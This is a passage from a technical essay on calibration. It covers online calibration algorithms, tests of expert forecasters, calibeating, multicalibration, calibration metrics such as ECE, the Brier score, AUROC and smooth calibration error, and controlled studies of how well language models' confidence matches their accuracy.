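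For example, suppose it has rained on 76 of the 100 days with a forecast of 65 percent, six more than the range allows, and on 67 of the 100 days with a forecast of 75 percent, three fewer than the range requires. The method then forecasts 65 percent with probability 3/9 and 75 percent with probability 6/9. If it forecasts 65 percent, the excess of six grows by 0.3 if it rains and shrinks by 0.7 if it stays dry. If it forecasts 75 percent, the shortage of three shrinks by 0.3 if it rains and grows by 0.7 if it stays dry. The probabilities balance these changes so that the sum of the squares of the excess and the shortage grows by less than 1 on average, whether or not it rains. After T days, each record is therefore off by about √T days at most, and this error as a share of T approaches zero as T grows.

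The opponent may know the method, the whole history and the odds, but must decide on the weather before seeing which figure the random draw produced. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that researchers often model nature as an opponent of this kind. An opponent who saw the figure first could send rain after 65 percent and sunshine after 75 percent, making both records worse. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) uses the term *leaky forecasts* for figures that the opponent sees before acting.

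Many real forecasts are leaky, meaning that people can see them before the outcome is settled and may act in ways that change it. For instance, a doctor may see a patient's risk score before choosing a treatment, and the treatment may change the outcome. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) prove that a forecaster can guarantee calibration without randomness, even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, provided the scoring blends neighboring forecasts smoothly. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, and the forecaster alternates between 49.9 and 50.1 percent. If the two forecasts are scored separately, each is off by about 50 points. If they are pooled, the average forecast is 50 percent, which matches the share of days with rain. Little is lost by using this weaker standard, since few people would act differently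 at 49.9 and 50.1 percent.

Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting" because the forecaster chooses each figure to offset past errors and makes no real prediction about tomorrow. Backcasting can also be slow. According to Gopalan and Hu, the 1998 method guarantees an average gap that shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of days, so halving the guaranteed gap takes eight times as many days.

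Feedback lets a system become calibrated even if it starts with no knowledge of its subject. A calibrated record alone therefore does not show that the system has any such knowledge.

### Harder tests

A stricter test checks calibration on selected groups of days as well as overall. Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) considers weather that repeats two dry days and two rainy ones. A constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated over all days, over the odd days and over the even days. It fails on days that follow two dry days in a row, because those days are always rainy. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster who randomizes can pass all such checks in the long run, including every check that a computer program could carry out. To do this, the forecaster has to learn the pattern from the outcomes, so passing many checks shows more than passing one.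 The proof guarantees that past forecasts will eventually agree with past weather, but not that the next forecast will be close to the true probability.

Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result the same year. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

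A one-day test helps show why. It can't fail someone who says 50 percent, because it would then fail an honest expert too often when the true chance is 50 percent. For longer tests, Sandroni treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who controls the weather. If the opponent had to announce a random strategy first, the forecaster could work out the true probabilities from it and pass. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do just as well by choosing a random strategy first. Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help, because the forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones.

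Researchers have found ways around Sandroni's result, but each has a price.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, require the expert to hand over a complete theory at the start, including the forecasts it would make after histories that never occur. They construct a test that almost never rejects the true theory, while every random strategy is certain to fail it on a topologically large set of sequences. A program can supply the extra forecasts more easily than a person can, because a tester can run a copy of the program on invented histories. However, Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that the test is likely to catch an ignorant expert, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. Their basic test also needs an infinite sequence of outcomes. A modified version can reject a theory after finitely many days, but it never finally accepts one.

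Another approach is to make cheating computationally hard. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a quick test in which the outcomes may spell out a large number followed by its factors. If a correct list of factors appears and the expert didn't give it high probability, the expert fails. Anyone who could always pass without knowing the source of the sequence could therefore factor large numbers, which most computer scientists think is infeasible. So the impostor in Sandroni's proof exists in principle but may need an impractical amount of computing.

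Testers can also make assumptions about the process that generates the data. Al-Najjar and colleagues consider only processes that people can learn from data and that eventually become largely predictable. The expert names a date by which she will be able to make sharp predictions, and only someone who knows the process can be confident of passing the test. The test works only if the true process fits the tester's assumptions.

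In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2026), Whitmeyer and Zhang redefine expertise as the ability to gather more evidence. Their expert starts with no better probabilities than a charlatan. The tester offers a fee, and in return the adviser names the outcome that seems least likely and pays a penalty if it happens. Suppose there are two possible outcomes and two theories, each giving a different outcome a 75 percent chance, and a pilot study identifies the right theory 75 percent of the time. An adviser who considers the theories equally likely pays the penalty half the time without the study and three-eighths of the time with it. With a fee of 45, a penalty of 100 and a study that costs 5, a charlatan with these beliefs expects to lose 5 and should refuse, while an expert expects to gain 2.5. Experts with any other initial beliefs also gain by accepting, but so does a charlatan who is already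 nearly sure of one theory. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan.

### Comparing rival forecasters

Finding the better of two forecasters is often easier than certifying one alone. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) describes Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's *cross-calibration* test. An ordinary calibration test groups days by one expert's forecast, while a cross-calibration test groups them by the combination of all the experts' forecasts. Suppose that it rains every other day, one expert correctly alternates between 100 percent and 0 percent, and another always says 50 percent. Each is calibrated alone, but the second fails the cross-calibration test because it always rains on the days when the forecasts are 100 and 50. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run,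 whatever the others do. If such an expert is among those tested, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only for a topologically small set of processes.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky prefer to compare experts by the probability each gave to the weather that occurred. If f and g are the probabilities that two experts gave to the whole sequence so far, the first expert's rating is f/(f + g). Suppose a fair coin decides the weather, and one expert always gives rain a 60 percent chance while the other always gives it 10 percent. After five rainy days and five dry ones, the first expert has given the sequence about 135 times as much probability as the second, for a rating of about 99 percent. The first expert is still wrong about the coin, so a high rating means only that the other expert did worse.

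This limit is serious when no forecaster in the comparison is well informed. Foster and Vohra's survey reports a result of Olszewski and Sandroni that several forecasters who don't know the truth can each make false forecasts that pass a test meant to select one who does, however the data turn out. Adding a second AI model to a comparison therefore helps most when there is some reason to think it has relevant information.

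### Correcting forecasts without losing what they contain

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

To compute them, one sorts the cases into groups with the same forecast. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the frequency in each group. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, so it is low when each group contains cases that turn out alike. For the four systems in the first section, the scores are:

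| System | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.063 | 0.210 | 0.273 |
| C | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| D | 0 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

A forecaster can drive the calibration score to zero with Foster and Vohra's method, but may discard real expertise in the process. Someone who correctly forecasts 100 and 0 percent on alternate days would gain nothing by switching to a method that ignores the pattern. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether a forecaster can become calibrated without making refinement worse.

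With hindsight, a forecaster can easily remove the whole calibration score while keeping the same groups of days. If it rained on 40 percent of the days with a forecast of 70 percent, the forecaster changes every 70 to 40. Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can do as well in the long run without hindsight, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. The corrected forecasts beat the originals by at least the originals' calibration score, which is why Foster and Hart call this *calibeating*. The guarantee holds for any weather, even if an opponent controls it.

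This largely answers Dawid's worry that correcting oneself might not help. For system B, the correction amounts to keeping a running count of outcomes. As outcomes arrive, the observed frequency approaches 70 percent, the reported confidence falls from 95 percent toward the same figure, and B's Brier score falls from 0.273 toward C's 0.210. The score goes no lower because the correction doesn't improve discrimination. The simple correction also doesn't guarantee that the new forecasts are calibrated, though Foster and Hart give a randomized version that does. Both versions work only when forecasts recur often enough to have a track record.

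Even a better forecast can cause trouble if people have adapted to an uncalibrated one. Foster and Hart describe an online retailer whose old sales forecasts were uncalibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than the forecast amounts. When the company switched to a calibrated and much more accurate neural network, it lost money until the team stopped compensating. If both models had been calibrated, the team could have used the new forecasts the same way it used the old ones.

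### Two worlds that look the same

Gopalan and Hu show what a calibrated record leaves out by comparing the real world with an imaginary one. The imaginary world has the same inputs and forecasts, but each outcome is drawn at random with exactly the probability the forecaster gave. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if pairs of forecasts and outcomes have the same distribution in both worlds. Someone who sees only a perfectly calibrated forecaster's pairs therefore cannot tell which world they came from.

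Someone who also sees the inputs may be able to tell the real world from the imaginary one. In the earlier example, the forecaster says 50 percent every day while rain falls on alternate days. Half of the days are rainy in both worlds, but someone who knows the date could tell them apart, because all the rain in the real world falls on odd days, while in the imaginary one it falls on odd and even days alike.

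*Multicalibration* uses this extra information by requiring forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. Suppose a program gives 10,000 patients a 20 percent risk of a disease, and 2,000 develop it. The program is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 500 patients have a certain medical history and 195 of those fall ill, their true rate is 39 percent, while the rate among the other 9,500 is 19 percent. The program fails a test that includes the smaller group, even though that group is too small to affect an overall score much.

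Multicalibration with a rich enough set of groups guarantees some accuracy, unlike ordinary calibration. Gopalan and Hu describe a result that such forecasts do at least as well as any predictor in a chosen class, under many different ways of scoring errors. A forecaster who always predicts the average can't achieve this in general, because the average is wrong for any group with an unusually high or low rate.

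The same requirement would change system C, which gives 70 percent confidence to everything. Suppose C's outputs fall into two recognizable groups, 600 cases where it is right 95 percent of the time and 400 where it is right 32.5 percent of the time. To be calibrated in both groups, C has to report those two figures, which makes it system D. But someone has to think of the groups and collect enough outcomes in each. If nobody suspects that the 400 cases are different, C passes every test and its operator has no reason to check those cases first.

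## Measures that reveal misplaced confidence

An operator who has outcomes can compare them with confidence in many ways, and each can miss a fault that another catches. Suppose a fifth system, E, makes 1,000 decisions:

| Confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 |
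| Average 87% | 1,000 | 810 | 81% | 0.06 |

### The overall gap

The simplest measure is average confidence minus accuracy, which for system E is 0.87 − 0.81 = 0.06. This is the average prediction error with its sign reversed. It detects uniform overconfidence such as system B's, where the gap is 0.25. To calculate accuracy, the operator needs to know only how many outputs were correct, not which ones.

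A post on an online forum proposes that AI models monitor this gap in themselves, calling the absolute difference between a model's predicted and actual accuracy "tension". A chatbot that expects to be right 95 percent of the time but is right 50 percent of the time has a tension of 0.45. A rise in tension is meant to reveal a drift in calibration before it causes visible problems. The post concedes that actual accuracy can't always be observed and suggests using proxies. If the proxy comes from the model's own answers, the model is like Roxanne, checking a gauge against itself. The measure is sound when it uses real outcomes, but the absolute value doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

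The overall gap can also be zero for a miscalibrated system. Suppose system F is the same as E, except that 270 of its 300 outputs at 80 percent are correct. F is then right 870 times in 1,000, which matches its average confidence of 87 percent, because the 30 extra correct outputs at 80 percent cancel the 30 missing ones at 95 percent. A user who acts only on outputs with confidence above 85 percent would reject 300 outputs that are right 90 percent of the time, even though F's tension would be zero.

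### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A *reliability diagram* plots each group's share of correct outputs against its confidence, so a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. E's points are at (0.95, 0.90), (0.80, 0.70) and (0.60, 0.60). The first two are below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. F's middle point, at (0.80, 0.90), is above it. A diagram without counts or error bars can mislead, since a point may be based on very few cases. E's third point is based on 100 outputs, which gives its 60 percent a standard error of about five percentage points, so it may be on the diagonal by chance.

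*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of outputs behind each:

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in group) × |share correct − confidence|.

E's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06, which equals the overall gap because none of E's groups is underconfident. F's ECE is also 0.06, so ECE detects the fault that the overall gap missed. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide the total into overconfidence and underconfidence. E's 0.06 is all overconfidence, while F has 0.03 of each.

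ECE limits how much a user can lose by believing a system. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, consider users who act only when a system's confidence is above some threshold. Suppose a user with a threshold of 75 percent loses 0.75 by acting on a wrong output and 0.25 by passing up a correct one. This user believes E's stated confidence of 80 percent and acts on 300 outputs that are right only 70 percent of the time. Acting on these outputs instead of passing them up adds an average loss of 0.015 per decision across all 1,000 decisions. With losses on this scale, the average loss added by taking confidence at face value never exceeds the ECE, whatever the threshold.

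Gopalan and Hu prove that ECE also measures how far the real world is from a hypothetical one where outcomes occur with exactly the stated probabilities. Someone shown one of E's confidence figures and its outcome, drawn from either world with equal chance, could identify which world they came from at most 53 percent of the time.

A system can have a low ECE and still lack discrimination, as system C does with an ECE of zero, or be miscalibrated within subgroups. Suppose E's outputs at 60 percent confidence come from two clinics, 50 from each, with 40 correct at the first and 20 at the second. E is then underconfident by 20 points at the first clinic and overconfident by 20 at the second, but its ECE is still 0.06. To detect this, the operator has to compute the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each clinic, as multicalibration requires for many groups at once.

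### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, responds to both calibration and discrimination. A correct output at 95 percent adds 0.05² and a wrong one adds 0.95². Over all of E's outputs the average is 0.1455. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

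- Reliability is what Foster and Hart call the calibration score, the average squared gap between confidence and the share correct. For E it is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0045. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share correct and the overall share. For E it is 0.6 × 0.09² + 0.3 × 0.11² + 0.1 × 0.21² = 0.0129, and higher is better.
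- Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For E it is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.1539.

Foster and Hart's refinement score is uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.1410 here.

The components of the Brier score are more informative than the total. If the operator recalibrated E, changing 95 percent to 90 and 80 percent to 70, its score would fall by only 0.0045. A system with the same accuracy that reported 81 percent confidence every time would score 0.1539, so E's varied confidence improves on a constant by only about 5 percent. Most of E's score comes from errors that its confidence barely distinguishes from correct answers. Comparing totals can also mislead. F has the same reliability as E and less resolution, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.1095, because it makes 60 fewer errors.

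### Why honest probabilities give the best score

A system can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If an output has a probability q of being correct and the system reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q. Statisticians call a score *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. E's outputs at 95 percent are right 90 percent of the time, so their expected score is 0.0925, compared with 0.09 if E had reported 90 percent.

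Some natural scores are not proper, such as the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome, as opposed to the squared difference. If the true probability is 90 percent, reporting 90 percent gives an expected score of 0.18, while reporting 100 percent improves it to 0.10. Training a system on this score would therefore teach it to claim certainty.

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the system gave to what happened. It is strictly proper and penalizes extreme confidence in wrong outputs more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong output at 95 percent confidence receives a logarithmic penalty of 3.0 and one at 99.99 percent receives 9.2, while the Brier penalties are 0.90 and almost 1. Which score is better depends on the decisions people will make. Rossellini and colleagues use Mark Schervish's result that proper scores are mixtures of the losses of users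 with different decision thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, and the logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100 percent.

ECE is not proper when an evaluator computes it from a finite sample. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) uses a set of events whose true probabilities are all different. With 1,000 events, the probabilities would be 0.1 percent, 0.2 percent and so on up to 100 percent. An honest forecaster gives a different figure for every event, so each group contains a single event, which either happens or doesn't, and the measured ECE will be about 0.33. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time will score about 0.01, despite knowing nothing about any particular event.

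This problem affects anyone who ranks systems by ECE, so researchers have looked for replacements. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proposes a truthful measure, meaning one that forecasters minimize by reporting honestly. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* proves that squaring the gaps in a binned ECE is enough to make it truthful in many cases, if the evaluator chooses the bins without looking at the outcomes. For sequential forecasts, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can be exactly truthful and also meet two basic requirements, roughly that calibrated forecasters get low errors and miscalibrated ones get high errors. Approximate truthfulness is still possible.

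### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians often summarize a reliability diagram by fitting a line to the log-odds. If p is the confidence and q the probability that the output is correct, the model is

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)).

A calibrated system has a = 0 and b = 1. The *calibration intercept* is usually the best-fitting a when b is fixed at 1. E's intercept is about −0.52, so the odds of a correct output are about 60 percent of what E's confidence implies. The *calibration slope* is the best-fitting b when both a and b are fitted. E's slope is about 0.76. A slope below 1 means confidence is too extreme, rising faster than accuracy.

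F's errors cancel out in the intercept, as they do in the overall gap, so the intercept is exactly zero. The slope, about 0.5, does show the problem. But an intercept and a slope cannot describe every pattern. E's fitted line implies that outputs at 60 percent confidence are right about 56 percent of the time, although the observed share is 60 percent. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which correcting a system with such a line, a method called Platt scaling, leaves it miscalibrated no matter how much data is available.

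### Measures of discrimination

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is the measure behind the 71 percent that ChatGPT achieved on open conjectures. E has 810 correct outputs and 190 wrong ones, which makes 153,900 pairs. The correct output has higher confidence in 78,600 pairs and the two tie in 53,700, so

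AUROC = (78,600 + 26,850) / 153,900 ≈ 0.69.

AUROC is 0.5 for a system whose confidence is unrelated to correctness, and 1 for a system that is always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If E replaced 95, 80 and 60 percent with 99.9, 99 and 98 percent, its AUROC would not change, although it would be far more overconfident.

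*Selective error* is closer to how people use a system. It is the error rate on the cases a system still answers after declining those where it is least confident. If E answers only the 60 percent of cases where it is most confident, 10 percent of its answers are wrong. The error rate rises to 16.7 percent if E answers 90 percent of cases, and to 19 percent if it answers all of them. With perfect discrimination, E could answer 81 percent of cases without an error. Selective error depends on both accuracy and discrimination, so a very accurate system can have a low selective error even if its confidence is uninformative.

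Counting the errors a system makes at high confidence also helps. E makes 60 of its 190 errors, or 32 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A reviewer who checked only outputs below 95 percent would miss those 60. This share doesn't measure calibration, though. System A is calibrated, but it makes all of its errors at 95 percent because it gives no other figure. An operator can judge calibration by comparing a system's error rate at high confidence with the rate implied by its stated confidence. At 95 percent confidence, E's error rate is 10 percent, while the implied rate is 5 percent.

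ECE and AUROC are poor at finding a few disastrous outputs. Suppose E had given 99.99 percent confidence to five of the 60 wrong outputs that it actually gave 95 percent. Its ECE would rise from 0.0600 to 0.0603, its Brier score would rise from 0.1455 to 0.1460, and its AUROC would fall by less than 0.01. Its logarithmic score would rise more noticeably, from 0.466 to 0.497. Checking the outputs with the highest confidence would give the clearest warning, since all five would be wrong.

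### Why ECE is hard to estimate

E gives only three different confidence figures, so each group is large. A neural network may give a confidence of 0.9312 only once. Grouping its outputs by exact confidence would then leave one output in each group, so analysts usually sort outputs into bins, such as 90 to 100 percent, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin.

Wide bins let errors cancel. If F's outputs at 95 and 80 percent share a bin, its measured ECE falls from 0.06 to zero. Narrow bins contain too few outputs, so chance variation looks like miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system produces 1,000 outputs with confidence close to 80 percent. With ten bins of 100 outputs, its measured ECE will typically be about 0.03. With 100 bins of ten, it will typically be about 0.10, which is higher than E's.

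Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out how many bins a test can afford. The setting is slightly different, with forecasts of a quantity such as temperature. Each forecast is a whole distribution, and if the forecasts are calibrated, the actual temperatures fall evenly across its percentiles. The maximum number of bins is

N = n²ε⁴ / (8z²),

where n is the number of cases, ε is the smallest error worth detecting, and z depends on the acceptable risk of a wrong verdict. In Kipnis's example there are 5,000 cases, and the percentiles are alternately too common and too rare, in 50 cycles across the range. The true error is 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin covers one full cycle and the error vanishes. The formula allows up to 303 bins, at a combined risk of 10 percent for false alarms and misses. An operator who wanted to detect an error half as large could afford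 only a sixteenth as many bins. The exact formula doesn't carry over to confidence in yes-or-no outcomes, but the same trade-off applies.

Tiny changes in confidence can also change ECE greatly. Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster facing two equally common cases, one in which an event always happens and one in which it never does. A forecast of 50 percent for both is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster instead says 50.1 percent for the first and 49.9 percent for the second, ECE jumps from zero to 0.499, because each forecast now applies to only one case and is about 50 points from the true rate. With binning, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how many bins to use. An even number of equal bins has a boundary at 50 percent that separates the two forecasts, while an odd number puts both in the middle bin. Adding one bin at a time therefore makes ECE alternate between nearly 0.5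 and zero.

Gopalan and Hu treat the jump as a defect, since an imperceptible change would make the forecaster calibrated again. Rossellini and colleagues adapt the example to show why someone might want a measure that jumps. An event happens 75 percent of the time, and the forecaster says slightly less than 75 percent when it will happen and slightly more when it won't. A user who acts only when the forecast is above 75 percent will act every time the event won't happen and never when it will. A user who knew the pattern would never make a mistake. The jump matters only to users whose threshold lies between the two forecasts.

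The same sensitivity makes ECE impossible to estimate reliably without further assumptions. Suppose a system's confidence is always close to 50 percent but never exactly the same twice. Each output might have an even chance of being correct, or the exact confidence figure might determine whether it is correct, with right and wrong figures too finely mixed for any sample to reveal the pattern. The records would look alike, but the average squared gap between confidence and the actual chance of being correct would be zero in the first case and about 0.25 in the second. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a general result implying that any estimator can be off by about 0.125 here, however large the sample.

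Practical methods rule out such patterns by assuming that accuracy doesn't fluctuate wildly as confidence changes. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, compute an upper limit on calibration error that holds with a chosen probability. They either assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises or add a little random noise to each confidence figure, which smooths out fluctuations. Noise of about 0.016 had almost no effect on how well classifiers ranked film reviews, spam and photographs. The limit comes within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true error only with about ten million cases. Ordinary binned ECE was very competitive on three of their four artificial data sets but failed completely on the fourth, where more data did not help.

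Berta and colleagues estimate a lower bound on calibration error. They fit a recalibration to part of the data and measure how much it reduces a suitable loss on the rest. Because no recalibration can remove more error than there is, this reduction is, on average, no larger than the true error. On tasks built from real classifiers, where the true error was known, their method was among the most accurate of 17.

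Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins. They sort outputs by confidence and multiply the prediction errors of neighboring outputs. In a calibrated system, one output's error doesn't predict the next one's, so the products average zero. In an overconfident system, both errors tend to be negative, so the average is positive. For E, the average would be about 0.0045, the same as the reliability part of its Brier score. But with 1,000 cases, chance moves the average by about 0.004, so this method could easily miss E's overconfidence.

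These difficulties arise mostly when ruling out small or intricate errors. E's fault is much easier to find. If its 95 percent confidence were accurate, about 570 of the 600 outputs would be correct, with a standard deviation of about 5, but only 540 are. An audit must check more cases to detect a smaller gap.

### Smooth calibration error and distance to calibration

*Smooth calibration error* is a measure that doesn't jump. It is the largest possible average of

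w(confidence) × (outcome − confidence),

where w is a weight between −1 and 1 that the analyst chooses for each level of confidence. If any weights are allowed, the maximum is the ECE. The smooth version adds the rule that the weights of two confidence levels can't differ by more than the levels themselves. Since 49.9 and 50.1 percent must then have nearly the same weight, the error in Gopalan and Hu's example falls from 0.499 to 0.0005.

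The smooth calibration error is also easier to estimate. In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) give an estimation error proportional to 1/√n for n test cases, so using four times as many cases halves it. They also give an upper bound on how much larger the smooth calibration error can be on new data than on the training data. The bound is looser for more flexible models.

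E's smooth calibration error is 0.06, the same as its ECE. F's is only 0.0045, because the weights at 80 and 95 percent can differ by at most 0.15, and 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.0045. Whether this low error is justified depends on F's *distance to calibration*, the smallest average change in confidence that would make the system calibrated. Suppose F could identify 30 of its wrong outputs at 95 percent and 30 of its correct outputs at 80 percent, and swapped their confidence figures. It would then be right on 570 of 600 outputs at 95 percent and 240 of 300 at 80 percent, which is perfect calibration. The swap changes 60 figures by 0.15 each, an average of 0.009 per output.

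If nothing in the inputs distinguishes those 60 outputs, the swap is impossible, and the nearest calibrated system is 0.06 away. F's record of confidence and outcomes is the same whether or not the swap is possible. Gopalan and Hu show more generally that an analyst with only such a record may be unable to tell a distance of about d from one of about d², such as 0.1 from 0.01.

*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) shows that analysts can only approximate the distance that Rossellini and colleagues describe as something they can estimate from data. Computing the exact distance is NP-hard even with a complete description of the data, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Estimating it from samples requires a number of cases that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With a sample of order 1/ε³, the natural estimate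 is at most ε too high, but it can still be far too low. Smooth calibration error needs only about 1/ε² cases, and *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as essentially the best approximation to the distance available from confidence and outcomes.

A low smooth calibration error gives users less assurance than a low ECE. The user who acts only above 85 percent loses 0.015 per decision by believing F, over three times F's smooth calibration error. Gopalan and colleagues construct far worse cases, in which the error is arbitrarily small but a user who trusts the forecasts suffers the maximum loss, while one who reinterprets them suffers none. They propose adding random noise to each forecast before acting on it, so that a tiny difference in the forecast can't determine the decision. This protects the average result but makes some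 individual decisions partly random.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that no measure can both limit the losses of every user who takes forecasts at face value and approach zero on samples from every calibrated forecaster. When each forecast in a sample is different, users can always find a better action for each one in hindsight, so even a perfect forecaster seems to have misled them.

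Rossellini and colleagues compare a user's decisions only with rules that become more willing to act as confidence rises. Their *cutoff calibration error*, the largest total gap within any single range of confidence, limits the user's loss compared with any such rule. It is 0.06 for E and 0.03 for F. They argue that other rules are unrealistic, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this restriction ignores some kinds of miscalibration. They keep the comparison with all rules and ask users to round the forecasts before acting. Binned ECE already gives such a guarantee, but its estimation error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. Their replacement, *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, comes close to the best possible rate. Rounding seems a smaller concession than restricting the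 rules, because users control how they round but can't check what shape a system's miscalibration takes.

### Matching measures to failures

| Failure | Example | What exposes it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform overconfidence | B gives 95% to everything and is right 70% of the time | Overall gap, calibration intercept, ECE, reliability diagram | AUROC, selective error |
| Subgroup overconfidence | E's outputs at 60% are right 80% of the time at one clinic and 40% at the other | Overall gap or ECE computed within each subgroup | Any of these measures computed only over all cases |
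| Calibrated but uninformative | A system gives 81% to everything and is right 81% of the time | AUROC of 0.5, resolution of zero, selective error that stays at 19% | Overall gap, ECE, smooth calibration error |
| Rare confident errors | Five wrong outputs in 1,000 have a confidence of 99.99% | Error rate at the highest confidence levels, logarithmic score | Overall gap, ECE, Brier score, AUROC |

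## Controlled tests of how confident AI models are when they are wrong

To test a language model's calibration, researchers ask it questions whose answers they know, measure its confidence in each answer, and compare that confidence with its accuracy. The results depend on which questions they ask, how they grade the answers, and how they measure confidence.

### Asking the model or reading its probabilities

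Researchers usually measure a model's confidence by asking it for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. They call this probability *stated* or *verbalized* confidence. The method works with any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings aren't public.

The alternative is to use the probabilities from which the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). Just before writing its answer letter, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose A, B, C and D get 0.60, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and other tokens share the rest. Dividing A's 0.60 by the four letters' total of 0.80 gives a confidence of 75 percent in A.

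Token probabilities become misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once its reasoning says "the answer is C," the model is almost certain to give C as its final answer, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence on three models. The token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence and were often slightly worse calibrated. But stated confidence is coarser. Models that don't specialize in reasoning gave a multiple of 5 percent about 91 percent of the time.

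Models' ratings of something other than their confidence may predict their errors better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and the effort the task took. For most models, effort or ability ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings did. Using each model's best scale instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because the best of seven scales will have done well partly by chance. An effort rating also isn't a probability, so an operator would need data on which answers were right to convert it into one.

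### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five existing question sets and a new one called LifeEval. Overall, the models gave an average confidence of 88 percent and were right 79 percent of the time.

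Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the questions. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6 percent correct. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them, all but one small model were underconfident. Psychologists reported the same *hard-easy effect* in people in the 1970s. The logic result is based on only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the analysis kept only those to which every model gave a usable answer.

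This pattern may be partly a statistical artifact. If researchers call a question hard because the models got it wrong, some of the hard questions will be ones where the models were just unlucky. The models will look overconfident on those questions even if their confidence was reasonable. Likewise, lucky guesses will make some questions look easy and the models look underconfident on them.

LifeEval avoids this by fixing the difficulty in advance. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks for a guess at the age of death. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

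P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance that such a person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the value of P for the best possible guess. It doesn't depend on the models' answers, and because the score is a probability, no single early or late death can affect it.

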